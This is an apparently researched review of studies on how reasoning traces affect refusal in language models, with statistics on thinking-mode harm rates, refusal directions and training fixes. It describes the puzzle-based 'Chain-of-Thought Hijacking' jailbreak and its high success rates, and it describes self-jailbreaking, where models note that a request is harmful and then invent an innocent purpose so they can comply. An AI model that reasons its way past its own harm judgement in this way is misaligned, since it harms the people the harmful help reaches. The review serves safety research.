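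Another 16 comparisons involve two distilled models whose reasoning can't be switched off. Yang compared them with the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. These comparisons show the largest gaps. The optimised string succeeded with 39.0% of AdvBench requests against the distilled Llama model and 0.2% against ordinary Llama 3. Yang points out that the ordinary models had received alignment training, which would explain at least part of the gap. Distillation can also weaken refusals, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of writing a reasoning trace.

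The remaining 24 comparisons involve closed models from Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Yang reused attacks that had already worked on the open models, to save computing and raise the success rate. Attacks had succeeded more often on the open models with thinking on, so the reused ones probably include many that work particularly well when a model is reasoning. The DeepSeek pair is also two models, a version of V3 and a version of R1, rather than one model in two modes.

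Yang then found that harmful responses tended to have longer traces than safe ones. A model that decides to comply may plan its answer at length, whereas one that decides to refuse has little left to work out, so the finding does not show that long traces cause harmful answers.

About a third of the harmful responses mentioned educational purposes. About 80% contained a phrase from a list of refusals and warnings, which Yang takes as a sign that the models detected the harm in the request and answered anyway. The 80% figure is weak evidence for this because the list includes "never", "is not" and "cannot" as well as "illegal and unethical", and those three turn up in almost any long text.

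### How much of the gap comes from the traces?

Qwen3-32B's results on SORRY-Bench show how much the scoring rule matters. Li and colleagues used 9,236 prompts from this benchmark, most of them reworded or jailbroken, and counted harmful traces as well as harmful answers. With thinking off, there is no trace, so the model can fail only by giving a harmful answer.

Without any of the study's four added attacks, the results were:

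- thinking off: 7.03% harmful, or about 650 responses
- thinking on, counting the trace or the answer: 21.88%, or about 2,020 responses
- thinking on, counting the answer alone: 13.30%, or about 1,230 responses

The gap between the modes can then be split into two parts:

total gap = 21.88 − 7.03 = 14.85 points

harmful traces followed by safe answers = 21.88 − 13.30 = 8.58 points

increase in harmful answers = 13.30 − 7.03 = 6.27 points

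Harmful traces that ended in a safe answer therefore account for 58% of the gap (8.58 ÷ 14.85). Li and colleagues report that thinking multiplied the model's harmful-output rate by 3.1, but for final answers alone the factor is 1.9, which is still a large increase.

Judging only the traces would also have missed harmful answers. The judge found the trace harmful in 16.76% of the responses, so in 21.88 − 16.76 = 5.12% it found the trace safe but the answer harmful. These cases make up more than a third of all harmful answers.

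The judge may also have overcounted harmful traces. Li and colleagues found that it had a slight tendency to flag traces that discuss a harmful request before refusing it. In one example, it called such a trace safe about 80% of the time, "controversial" 10% and unsafe 10%. Taking the majority of nine judgements removes nearly all of this error, because if each has a 10% chance of being "unsafe", five or more of the nine will be "unsafe" less than once in a thousand times. But voting can't correct the judge when it consistently mislabels a trace.

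The same calculation is possible for three other hybrids in the study. All figures are percentages of the SORRY-Bench prompts.

| Model | Thinking off | On, answer alone | On, trace or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79 | 11.48 | 15.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47 | 9.25 | 15.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03 | 13.30 | 21.88 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92 | 9.12 | 12.31 |

In the two smaller Qwen3 models, traces followed by safe answers account for even more of the gap (61% and 69%). Their rate of harmful answers rose by less than three points.

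### Models that become safer

By contrast, thinking lowered the harmful-output rate of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106B model from the Chinese company Zhipu, by 2.6 points under the strict rule and by 5.8 points for final answers alone. Its rate with thinking off was the highest of the four models, so it had more room to improve.

Across the jailbreaks in SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, Li and colleagues found that thinking also made Seed-OSS-36B and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models safer, but made the Qwen3 models and Huawei's openPangu less safe. These attacks were in the user's prompt. When the attacker could write the start of the model's turn, thinking made most of the models safer.

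Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found the same split with a different method. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. For each prompt, they generated 32 responses with a reasoning trace and 32 without, and recorded whether most responses in each set were refusals. Four safety classifiers labelled only the final answers. Generating 32 responses makes it much less likely that one unusual response decides the result.

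Switching reasoning on left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi tended to comply with more harmful and more harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. None of the four improved at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

A test that contains only harmful requests cannot show whether the Qwen3 models became worse at recognising harm or more willing to answer everything. These results suggest that at least part of the increase for Qwen3-8B comes from this greater willingness, which also makes the model more useful to people with legitimate questions.

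The GPT-OSS results are harder to interpret because users can adjust how much these models reason but cannot turn reasoning off, so researchers have to force a direct answer. In one example from Li and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B still wrote out harmful reasoning before refusing, even though they had tried to suppress the trace. Thinking mode's advantage in GPT-OSS may therefore come partly from letting the model work in its usual format.

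*SafeRBench* (2025) reports that the effect also changes direction with model size within the Qwen3 family. Thinking increased risk in the 0.6B and 235B models, but at sizes in between it led to more refusals and to answers that were less dangerous and harder to act on. This conflicts with Latif and colleagues, who found increases at 1.7B and 4B, and with Mao and colleagues, who found increases from 8B to 32B. The results may differ because *SafeRBench* grades how risky and how usable a response is, while the other two studies count harmful answers. A model could give harmful answers slightly more often even if each one is less useful to an attacker.

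### Comparisons between different models

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, a paper from the LLMSEC workshop on language model security, found reasoning models slightly more robust overall. They used 35 automated tests, called probes, on three pairs of models. The average attack success rate was 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the others. The difference varied widely with the type of attack:

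| Attack type | Number of probes | Ordinary models (%) | Reasoning models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search (TAP) | 1 | 30.8 | 63.0 |
| Added string of characters | 1 | 7.7 | 29.9 |
| Role-play | 17 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| Overriding instructions | 6 | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Malware | 4 | 84.4 | 65.5 |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1 | 4.4 |

The reasoning models' small overall advantage depends on how the attack types are weighted. Nearly half of the probes are role-play prompts, while the two attacks that hurt the reasoning models most have one probe each. If all seven types count equally, the reasoning models do slightly worse, averaging 45.1% against 44.4% for the ordinary models.

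The 32-point gap under TAP, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak for another, is also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with only 27 responses per model. The attack's success rate rose from 3.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 81.5% for R1. It also rose in the Qwen pair, from 40.7% to 81.5%, but fell in the Llama pair, from 48.1% to 25.9%.

The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. In the Qwen pair, Krishna and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ with a model specialised for programming. In the Llama pair, the ordinary model has 70 billion parameters and comes from Meta, while the reasoning model has 49 billion and comes from Nvidia. These differences could affect safety as much as the reasoning trace does.

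DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a closer match, since they have the same size and design. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) tested both models on 200 HarmBench requests, with Llama Guard as the judge. R1 gave harmful responses to 30.0% of the requests and V3 to 18.0%. Half of the difference came from requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, where R1 responded harmfully to 13 of 28 requests and V3 to one. With jailbreaks written by R1, the rates rose to 72.5% for R1 and 66.0% for V3, a gap small enough to be chance with 200 requests.

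Even comparing R1 with V3 does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models learned to refuse through separate training. DeepSeek started R1 from V3's base model, before the training that produced the finished V3. It then trained R1 on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, followed by more reinforcement learning. Marjanović and colleagues link R1's weak results to a lack of extensive safety training.

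Other tests of R1 and V3 gave mixed results on which is safer. R1 did better than V3 in two of the five tests by Zhou and colleagues and worse in two. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues, R1 was slightly more robust overall, scoring 34.9% to V3's 39.1% (lower is better). These results do not support a general claim that reasoning made R1 less safe than V3.

### Which results hold up?

The strongest on/off results use the same weights in both modes, judge only final answers and do not select requests by whether they worked on another model. The figures from Mao and colleagues, Latif and colleagues and the answer-only columns from Li and colleagues meet these conditions. They include ten comparisons within Qwen3, and thinking increased harmful answers in all ten, by 1.7 to 10.6 points. If thinking had no effect and each result were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, all ten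 would rise about once in a thousand times. The results are not fully independent, because the models share a developer and much of their training, and some appear in more than one study. But the three teams used different judges and mostly different requests, so a quirk of one test can't explain the pattern.

There is much less evidence for other model families. GLM-4.5-Air became safer with thinking on, and two teams found the same for GPT-OSS-20B, subject to the earlier caveat that its reasoning can't be switched off. None of these studies tested a leading closed model of late 2026 in both modes. Thinking mode makes Qwen3 slightly less safe, but this may not be true of other developers' models.

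## How can a long reasoning trace weaken refusal?

A long reasoning trace may weaken refusal by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful words in the request. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, call this refusal dilution. They found that in two open models, a signal linked to refusal weakened as the amount of harmless reasoning increased. It is less certain that this explains why their jailbreak works, because they did not measure how often models refused when only the amount of harmless reasoning changed.

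### The hypothesis

Attention is the step in which a language model gathers information from earlier text. A model has many attention heads, small units that do this in parallel. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token a score *s* and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all earlier tokens

If a harmful request takes up 30 tokens of a 300-token prompt and every token has the same attention score, the request gets 10% of the attention when the trace begins, but only 1% after 2,700 tokens of reasoning. Real attention heads score some tokens far higher than others, so a head can keep most of its attention on the harmful words if their scores are high enough.

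Zhao and colleagues propose that harmful words strengthen the refusal signal and harmless words weaken it. Once harmless reasoning takes up most of the model's attention, the signal can fall below the level needed for a refusal.

Harmless text in the prompt could also weaken refusal, even without any reasoning. *RAPO* (2026) represents a prompt mathematically as the average of one harmful idea and *k* harmless ones. If the harmful idea alone produces a safety signal of *δ*, the whole prompt produces *δ* ÷ (*k* + 1), so nine harmless ideas cut the signal to a tenth. The averaging is an assumption, but the jailbreak adds harmless text to both the prompt and the trace, so its success may not be due to the trace alone.

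### The attack and its success rates

The attacker combines a harmful request with a difficult but harmless puzzle, so that the model reasons about the puzzle at length before it responds to the request. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 100 HarmBench requests and compared it with three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models:

| Model | Best of three earlier attacks (%) | Puzzle attack (%) |
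|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 99 |
| o4-mini | 65 | 94 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66 | 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22 | 94 |

The attack also succeeded on every request against DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. The responses were judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the targets. An error of a few points in its judgements would not matter much next to gaps of 29 points or more.

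These rates show that the attack was effective, but not that long reasoning was the cause. The researchers revised the prompts over repeated attempts, using both the target model's compliance and the length of its trace as feedback. The final prompts may therefore have worked partly because they disguised the request well.

No other team appears to have published a replication of the attack. Zhao and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI about it before publication, and several were considering countermeasures. The tested models also all date from 2025, so the reported rates may not apply to the companies' current models.

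### Measuring refusal inside a model

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates in every layer. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in these activations largely controls refusal in ordinary models. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful instructions and subtract the average for harmless ones:

refusal direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

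Zhao and colleagues scale this direction to length 1 and call it *v*. They then define the refusal component as the inner product of *v* and the activation *h* of the last token:

refusal component = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ

If each activation had only two numbers and *v* were (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (5, 10) would have a refusal component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. An activation of (2, 1) would have a component of 2, a much weaker refusal signal.

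To check that the direction affects behaviour, the researchers removed it from the activations of Qwen3-14B, and compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%. When they added the direction, compliance with harmless instructions fell from 94% to 1%. They had picked the layer and token position where removal weakened refusal most, which favours a large effect, but changes of 80 and 93 points leave little doubt that the direction affects compliance in this model.

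### What changes as the trace grows

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write puzzle-solving traces of 47,000 tokens. They cut text from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest with 1,000 tokens, and measured the refusal component at the end of each. The prompt stayed the same, so this test comes closer to isolating length than comparing different prompts would.

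The component was near zero in the early layers and became pronounced after about layer 15 of 40. For harmful requests, it fell as the trace grew, most strongly in the late layers. The same happened when a simple jailbreak surrounded the request. For harmless requests, the component hardly changed. GPT-OSS-20B showed a smaller decline over traces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the longest the team's hardware could handle. Zhao and colleagues interpret the middle layers as encoding the strength of a safety check and the late layers as encoding its result.

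The researchers measured the component where the puzzle reasoning ended, before the model considered the user's request. The signal could recover in that later part of the trace, so the measurement is limited evidence about the final answer. Ri and colleagues saw a similar recovery in all four models from their on/off test. Activations from responses that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance were easy to tell apart at the start of the trace, harder in the middle and easier again at the end.

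To find out whether attention moved away from the harmful words, Zhao and colleagues calculated an attention ratio:

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request ÷ attention to the puzzle in the prompt

The ratio fell from 0.190 with a 1,000-token trace to 0.158 with a 4,000-token trace, a drop of 17%. The change was concentrated in layers 25 to 32. If the prompt contained only the request and the puzzle, the request's share of the attention to the prompt would have fallen from about 16% to 14%.

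This ratio does not measure the dilution that the hypothesis proposes, because it leaves out attention to the trace. If the trace took nine tenths of the attention away from both the request and the puzzle, the ratio would stay the same. The fall in the ratio shows a modest shift of attention from the request to the puzzle. Attention maps for ten successful jailbreaks fit the hypothesis better. As the model began its harmful answer, most of its attention was on the harmless reasoning and little was on the request. But this pattern might appear in any text that follows a long trace, so the maps would need to be compared with maps of refusals.

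The researchers also disabled 60 heads whose attention ratio fell as the trace grew. This reduced the refusal component much more than disabling random heads did, and it nearly erased the difference between harmful and harmless requests. These heads therefore help produce the refusal component, and those in layers 15 to 23 had more effect than those in later layers. However, the test used a 1,000-token trace and measured the component, not the number of refusals, so it does not show that a long trace causes harmful answers by weakening these heads.

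### Evidence for dilution outside reasoning traces

Other research supports the general idea that harmless text can make harmful text harder for a model to detect. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), Llama 3 became worse at picking out a fixed number of harmful sentences as the researchers added harmless ones.

*LongGuard* (2026) separates the effect of input length on safety classifiers from the effect of diluting unsafe text with harmless text. When harmless text filled the input, the classifiers caught 76% of unsafe samples at about 250 tokens but only 25% at 32,000. When repeated unsafe text filled the input, the share caught fell only from about 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore reduced detection more than length alone did.

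*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), which studies how language models lose track of their prompt as they write, tests the cause more directly. Its experiment cancels dilution by adding log(tokens so far ÷ tokens in the prompt) to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. In the earlier example, with a 300-token prompt and 3,000 tokens in total, this multiplies the weight of each prompt token by ten, which makes up for the tenfold loss.

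Before training, the prompt's influence faded at a rate of 0.35–0.71, depending on the layer, and this correction cut the rate to 0.06–0.10. In the trained model, a uniform correction left a rate of 0.11–0.29, while a correction fitted to each attention head reversed the fading. Dilution is therefore a cause of forgetting in these models, but the experiment did not involve refusal. A comparable test for refusal would be to increase attention to the harmful words during a long trace and check whether the model refuses again.

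*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) argues that the distance between tokens also contributes to weaker refusal. Models such as Qwen3 encode word order by rotating activations, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. The paper derives that this score tends to fall with distance, so a safety instruction at the start of the text would lose influence as the trace grows, even without competition from other tokens. But this is an average tendency, and training can produce heads that attend strongly to distant text.

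Most recent models still refuse a plainly worded harmful request in a very long input. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) placed AdvBench requests in up to 64,000 tokens of other text and tested 15 models. The average share of safe responses fell only from 100% to 95%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 55%. A response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest score for harmful compliance, so the test may have missed partial failures. The added text was also part of the input, and a model might treat its own reasoning differently.

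### Does length itself reduce refusal?

Before developing their attack, Zhao and colleagues tested s1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The model complied with 27% of them when its reasoning was cut to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

Chance is unlikely to explain either increase. For two independent rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* requests, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about:

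1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]

The increase is 24 points (±13) from minimal to normal reasoning and 29 points (±13) from normal to extended reasoning.

But neither step isolates the effect of length. The second step changed the prompt as well as the trace, and an instruction to work through a request in detail may encourage compliance by itself. Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives predicts this, because refusing would mean disobeying the instruction. The first step replaced a real trace with a placeholder, which removed the reasoning's content as well as shortening it. A nearly empty trace may also act as a cue to refuse. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that focus on the empty trace when thinking mode is off and reports that these heads support refusal. The s1 model may not have learned the same cue, but the possibility that it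 did makes the 27% figure harder to interpret.

GPT-5-mini does not show the same rise. Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on 50 HarmBench requests at three settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort.

With 50 requests per setting, each rate has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points. The change from minimal to high effort is −4 points, plus or minus 18, so the true effect could range from a 22-point fall to a 14-point rise. If all three settings used the same 50 requests, comparing the results request by request might narrow this range.

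The test therefore rules out a rise as large as the 53 points in s1, but not a moderate effect in either direction, so it doesn't show that more effort makes the model safer. The effort setting is also only an indirect measure of trace length, because the puzzle may produce a long trace at any setting. Still, the 72% success rate at minimal effort suggests the attack may not need much reasoning to work.

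Ri and colleagues controlled length without changing the prompt. They cut each trace to between 20% and 80% of its natural length and forced the model to answer. They also blocked the marker that ends the trace, so the model had to keep reasoning past its usual stopping point.

As in the on/off test, more reasoning tended to increase harmful compliance in every model except GPT-OSS-20B, but only up to the model's natural reasoning length. Reasoning beyond that length made little difference in any of the four models. If length alone weakened refusal, harmful compliance should have kept rising.

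This does not refute refusal dilution, because the extra reasoning was about the request itself. Such reasoning often repeats or discusses the harmful words, which could keep the refusal signal strong, whereas the puzzle attack fills the trace with an unrelated subject. A better test would let the model continue from each of Zhao and colleagues' shortened puzzle traces and count how often it refused.

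### Gradual fading or a sudden drop?

If dilution weakens refusal, the refusal signal should fade gradually as the trace grows. Two studies of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 instead found sudden drops, one at the start of the trace and the other at the end.

*First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the signal falls when reasoning begins, around the first token the model writes, which is too early for a long trace to be the cause. The 8B model also shows a drop for harmless requests, but the pattern is more consistent for harmful ones, where it is associated with unsafe behaviour.

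Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that in models with weak safety training, the refusal signal stayed high through most of the trace and fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The team also found attention heads that suppress refusal, and disabling a small share of them reduced attack success to below 10%. Cutting the trace short raised the refusal rate, as in the s1 test, but Yin and colleagues attribute this to a smaller drop at the end.

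The studies may disagree because they measured different things. *First Token Matters* tracks activations along a refusal direction, while Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from normal answers to ordinary ones. Their classifier may have learned to recognise harmful topics as well as refusal. If so, its high score during the trace could partly mean that the model was still processing a harmful topic. Neither result rules out dilution under the puzzle attack, but both suggest that refusal can fail without a long stretch of harmless reasoning.

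A trace can also strengthen refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that a distilled 8B R1 model refused, and pushed its activations away from the refusal direction. The share of requests with which it then complied depended on the trace:

| Trace | Activations changed? | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0 |
| Original | Yes | 39 |
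| None | Yes | 70 |
| Rewritten by the model under the change | Yes | 94 |
| Same rewritten trace | No | 48 |

The original traces helped the model refuse, since it complied 31 percentage points more often without them. All of these traces had led to refusals, so they probably contained reasons to refuse. The rewritten traces weakened refusal instead, and the model complied in almost half the cases even after the researchers stopped changing its activations.

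These results come from one small model, but *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar finding for GPT-OSS-20B: the reasoning trace can tip the model towards refusal or compliance, even though it represents the request as harmful. The effect of a trace on refusal therefore depends on its content as well as its length.

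## Why do models reason their way to a harmful answer?

Some reasoning models note in their reasoning trace that a request is harmful, then assume an innocent purpose for it and comply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports this behavior in nine open models that had learned to reason from harmless material, mainly mathematics, science and code. The user doesn't need to disguise the request, because the model supplies the excuse itself. It is less clear whether the excuse causes the harmful answer, since the same training also makes a model more inclined to comply before it writes any reasoning.

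### How often it happens

The nine models had 0.6B to 32B parameters and were built on Qwen, Llama and Phi models. Three were s1.1 models, which were trained to reason on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems. Two were distilled R1 models, and the other four included one from Microsoft and one from Nvidia. Yong and Bach sent each model the 313 StrongREJECT requests, set the trace length at 500 tokens, and had GPT-5 score the final answers from 1 to 5.

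The models produced harmful outputs less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% of the time after it. Any answer that scored above 1 counted as harmful, even if it was mostly unhelpful but contained one useful detail. A stricter threshold would lower the rates but would probably not remove a gap this large.

GPT-5 also searched the traces for sentences that justify complying with a harmful request. Yong and Bach labelled 250 traces by hand to check GPT-5's labels. GPT-5 found 93% of the traces that contained such a sentence, and 94% of the traces it flagged did contain one. Across the models, self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the cases that ended in a harmful answer. The remaining cases had no such sentence, so something else must explain them.

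The justifications fall into six kinds: the user means well (as a security professional testing defences, for instance), the question is hypothetical, it is for education, it is for fiction, helping could do some good, or a legal exception might apply. Yong and Bach sorted 100 traces from five models by hand and found good intentions, hypothetical questions and good outcomes among the most common. They did not find the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the training data for s1.1, so the model did not simply copy them from there.

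In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This figure partly follows from the definition given to GPT-5, which described self-jailbreaking as rationalising a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful. The models also labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests "unsafe" when asked directly. But all of these requests are harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

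### Compliance and perceived harm

To see what changes inside a model, Yong and Bach looked for a compliance direction and a perceived-harmfulness direction in its activations, using the same method as for the refusal direction. For compliance, they prompted the original Qwen model either to help with every request or to decline every request. For perceived harmfulness, they prompted it to classify every request as harmful or every request as safe. The two directions were nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 would mean identical). A model can therefore become more compliant without representing a request as less harmful.

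At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, the compliance score was strongly negative for the original Qwen model and strongly positive for s1.1-7B. The reasoning training had already shifted the model towards complying.

The scores also changed during the trace. In 102 self-jailbreaking cases that they had labelled by hand, Yong and Bach measured both scores before and after the sentence with the excuse. They then had the model rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking, leaving everything before it unchanged.

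| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 | +0.1 |

All six kinds of excuse raised compliance scores and lowered perceived harmfulness scores. Supposing a hypothetical scenario raised compliance most (+4.4), and assuming good intentions lowered perceived harmfulness most (−4.1). Legal speculation had the smallest effect on both.

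This is a well-controlled test of what the sentence does to the model's activations, but Yong and Bach did not report how often the rewritten sentence led to a refusal. They did show that perceived harmfulness affects the answer. Without intervention, about 90% of the answers after self-jailbreaking outlined how to carry out the request. When the researchers pushed the activations back towards "harmful" just after the excuse, refusals increased with the strength of the push. However, a strong enough push might produce refusals whatever had caused the compliance, so this result does not show that the excuse caused it.

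### Which harmless training weakens refusal?

The effect of reasoning training on safety depends on how the model learns to reason. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after this training on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. Two 32B models that learned by imitating written reasoning, s1.1 and OpenThinker, gave harmful responses about 25 percentage points more often than the Qwen model they started from. Models that learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct mathematics or working code, gave harmful responses about 3 points less often on average than before the training.

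That average fell because of a mathematics model that already answered 63% of the largest prompt set harmfully before the new training, so it had few refusals left to lose. The three models that started from instruction-trained versions of Qwen all got slightly worse on the same set. The 32B model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, still far below the 50.3% of s1.1-32B.

Cho and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning preserves safety when success at the task is unrelated to safety. Their proof treats training as choosing among paths of reasoning. Training makes successful paths more likely, while a penalty limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. If successful paths are no more or less safe than others, average safety stays the same. That condition has to be tested in practice, and Yong and Bach report a case where it may fail. UniReason, a model they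 studied that was trained only by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems, also showed self-jailbreaking. The other reinforcement-trained model they studied, from Nvidia, is less informative because it started from a distilled R1 model.

The content of the training also matters. *When Thinking Backfires* reports experiments on eight models, with GPT-4.1 judging their responses to harmful requests. Training on school mathematics problems with worked solutions raised the harmful-output rate by about 5 points on average. Training the models only to copy text from the same problems barely changed the rate (−0.05 points), so exposure to mathematics text alone does not explain the rise.

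The same researchers then wrote two versions of a set of long solutions, one with shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it or following only part of an instruction, and one with the shortcuts edited out. All eight models became less safe after training on the version with shortcuts, and five became safer after training on the edited one. The two versions were similar in length, so the reasoning habits a model learns seem to matter more than how much it writes. Seeking easy confirmation could plausibly lead to self-jailbreaking, where the model makes a convenient assumption about the user in its reasoning trace without evidence.

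### Where the trace turns

Mao and colleagues tried to find where reasoning fails in traces from larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They divided each trace into three stages: risk awareness, where the model identifies whether the request is harmful; risk analysis, where it assesses that risk; and response strategy, where it settles how to answer. They call a failure of risk awareness "harm misidentification", and use "self-jailbreak" for cases where the model identifies the harm but a later stage overrides that judgement.

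Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed, and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. They sorted these cases into three types:

- Warning (57% to 59%, depending on the model): the trace treats a disclaimer as enough to make a harmful answer acceptable.
- Benign reframing (37% to 41%): the trace reinterprets the request as innocent.
- Logical fallacies (2% to 5%): the model gets caught in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt and reasons wrongly from them.

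These shares look much higher than Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%, but most of the difference could come from the definition. Mao and colleagues also count cases where the model gives a warning and then answers, which need not involve any excuse. Without those cases, self-jailbreak would account for about 40% of R1's harmful answers (93.7% × 43%), which is within Yong and Bach's range. Mao and colleagues also used different prompts, taken from WildJailbreak. These can already contain an innocent cover story, so some of the "self-jailbreaks" may follow the attacker's suggestion.

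A language model assigned the labels, which correlated well with those of two human experts (0.83 to 0.85 for self-jailbreak). People who checked the three-stage division found it at least 90% accurate. Most disagreements were about the borders between categories, such as where analysis ends and strategy begins.

### Training the model not to do it

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning problems in its training data. Each example contains a harmful request, a reasoning trace that cites the relevant safety policy and explains how the request breaks it, and a refusal. They took the examples from STAR-1, a public set of 1,000. They also retrained a Llama 8B model in the same way. The table shows harmful-output rates in percent.

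| Test | s1.1-7B | With safety examples | Llama 8B | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, no jailbreak | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive jailbreak | 85.4 | 14.3 | 87.2 | 16.7 |
| Request in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| Attacker-written response prefix | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The retrained s1.1 model kept its scores in mathematics and science. More of the same data added little, as the Llama model's rate on WildJailbreak fell only to 21.4% with all 1,000 STAR-1 examples. Yong and Bach suggest that developers need to include jailbreaks in the safety examples, since STAR-1 has only plain requests.

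About 37% of the retrained s1.1 model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace. The model refused anyway, possibly because its compliance score had fallen.

Chain-of-Guardrail, Mao and colleagues' remedy, instead repairs the part of the trace that went wrong. They collected 15,000 harmful requests, had the model respond, and classified any self-jailbreak in the trace. Under Safety Recomposition, the model keeps its original recognition of the risk but rewrites the analysis and strategy to lead to a safe answer. Under Safety Backtrack, it keeps the whole flawed trace and adds a self-check that corrects the error. The researchers then trained the model on the repaired traces and the safe answers that followed.

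Safety Backtrack keeps the flawed passages as context during training but does not train the model to reproduce them. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 8.0% with this method and 22.4% when the model was trained on the whole trace.

The results for Qwen3-32B, in percent, were:

| Test | Original | Recomposition | Backtrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, harmful | 48.2 | 7.3 | 14.8 |
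| StrongREJECT, harmful | 12.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 35.2 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Automated jailbreak (PAIR), harmful | 80.4 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Mathematics, science and code, correct | 85.8 | 84.9 | 83.6 |

Both versions reduced reasoning ability only slightly. In the same study, further training on STAR-1 lowered the model's reasoning average to 77.0%. Yong and Bach may have avoided such a loss because they mixed safety examples into the reasoning training instead of adding them afterwards, although they also used far fewer safety examples.

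Neither remedy proves that self-jailbreaking causes harmful answers. Both train the model to refuse as well as to reason differently, and the refusal training alone could explain some of the improvement.

### Does the trace cause the answer or rationalise it?

An excuse in the reasoning trace might cause a model to comply when it would otherwise have refused, or the model might already have been likely to comply before it wrote the excuse. The second explanation fits the compliance score of s1.1-7B, which was high before the trace began, and several results from Ri and colleagues.

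A simple classifier trained on the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace could often predict whether the response would end in refusal. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, it ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. When Ri and colleagues cut traces to their first fifth and sampled eight answers from each, the answers usually agreed on whether to refuse, which suggests that the rest of the trace rarely changed the outcome.

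Traces often appear to change direction, arguing for refusal and then for compliance, or the reverse. For each switch, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from the trace before the switch and 100 from after it. In about 74% of cases, at least 95 of the 100 answers sampled before the switch already agreed, so the outcome was nearly settled before the text changed direction.

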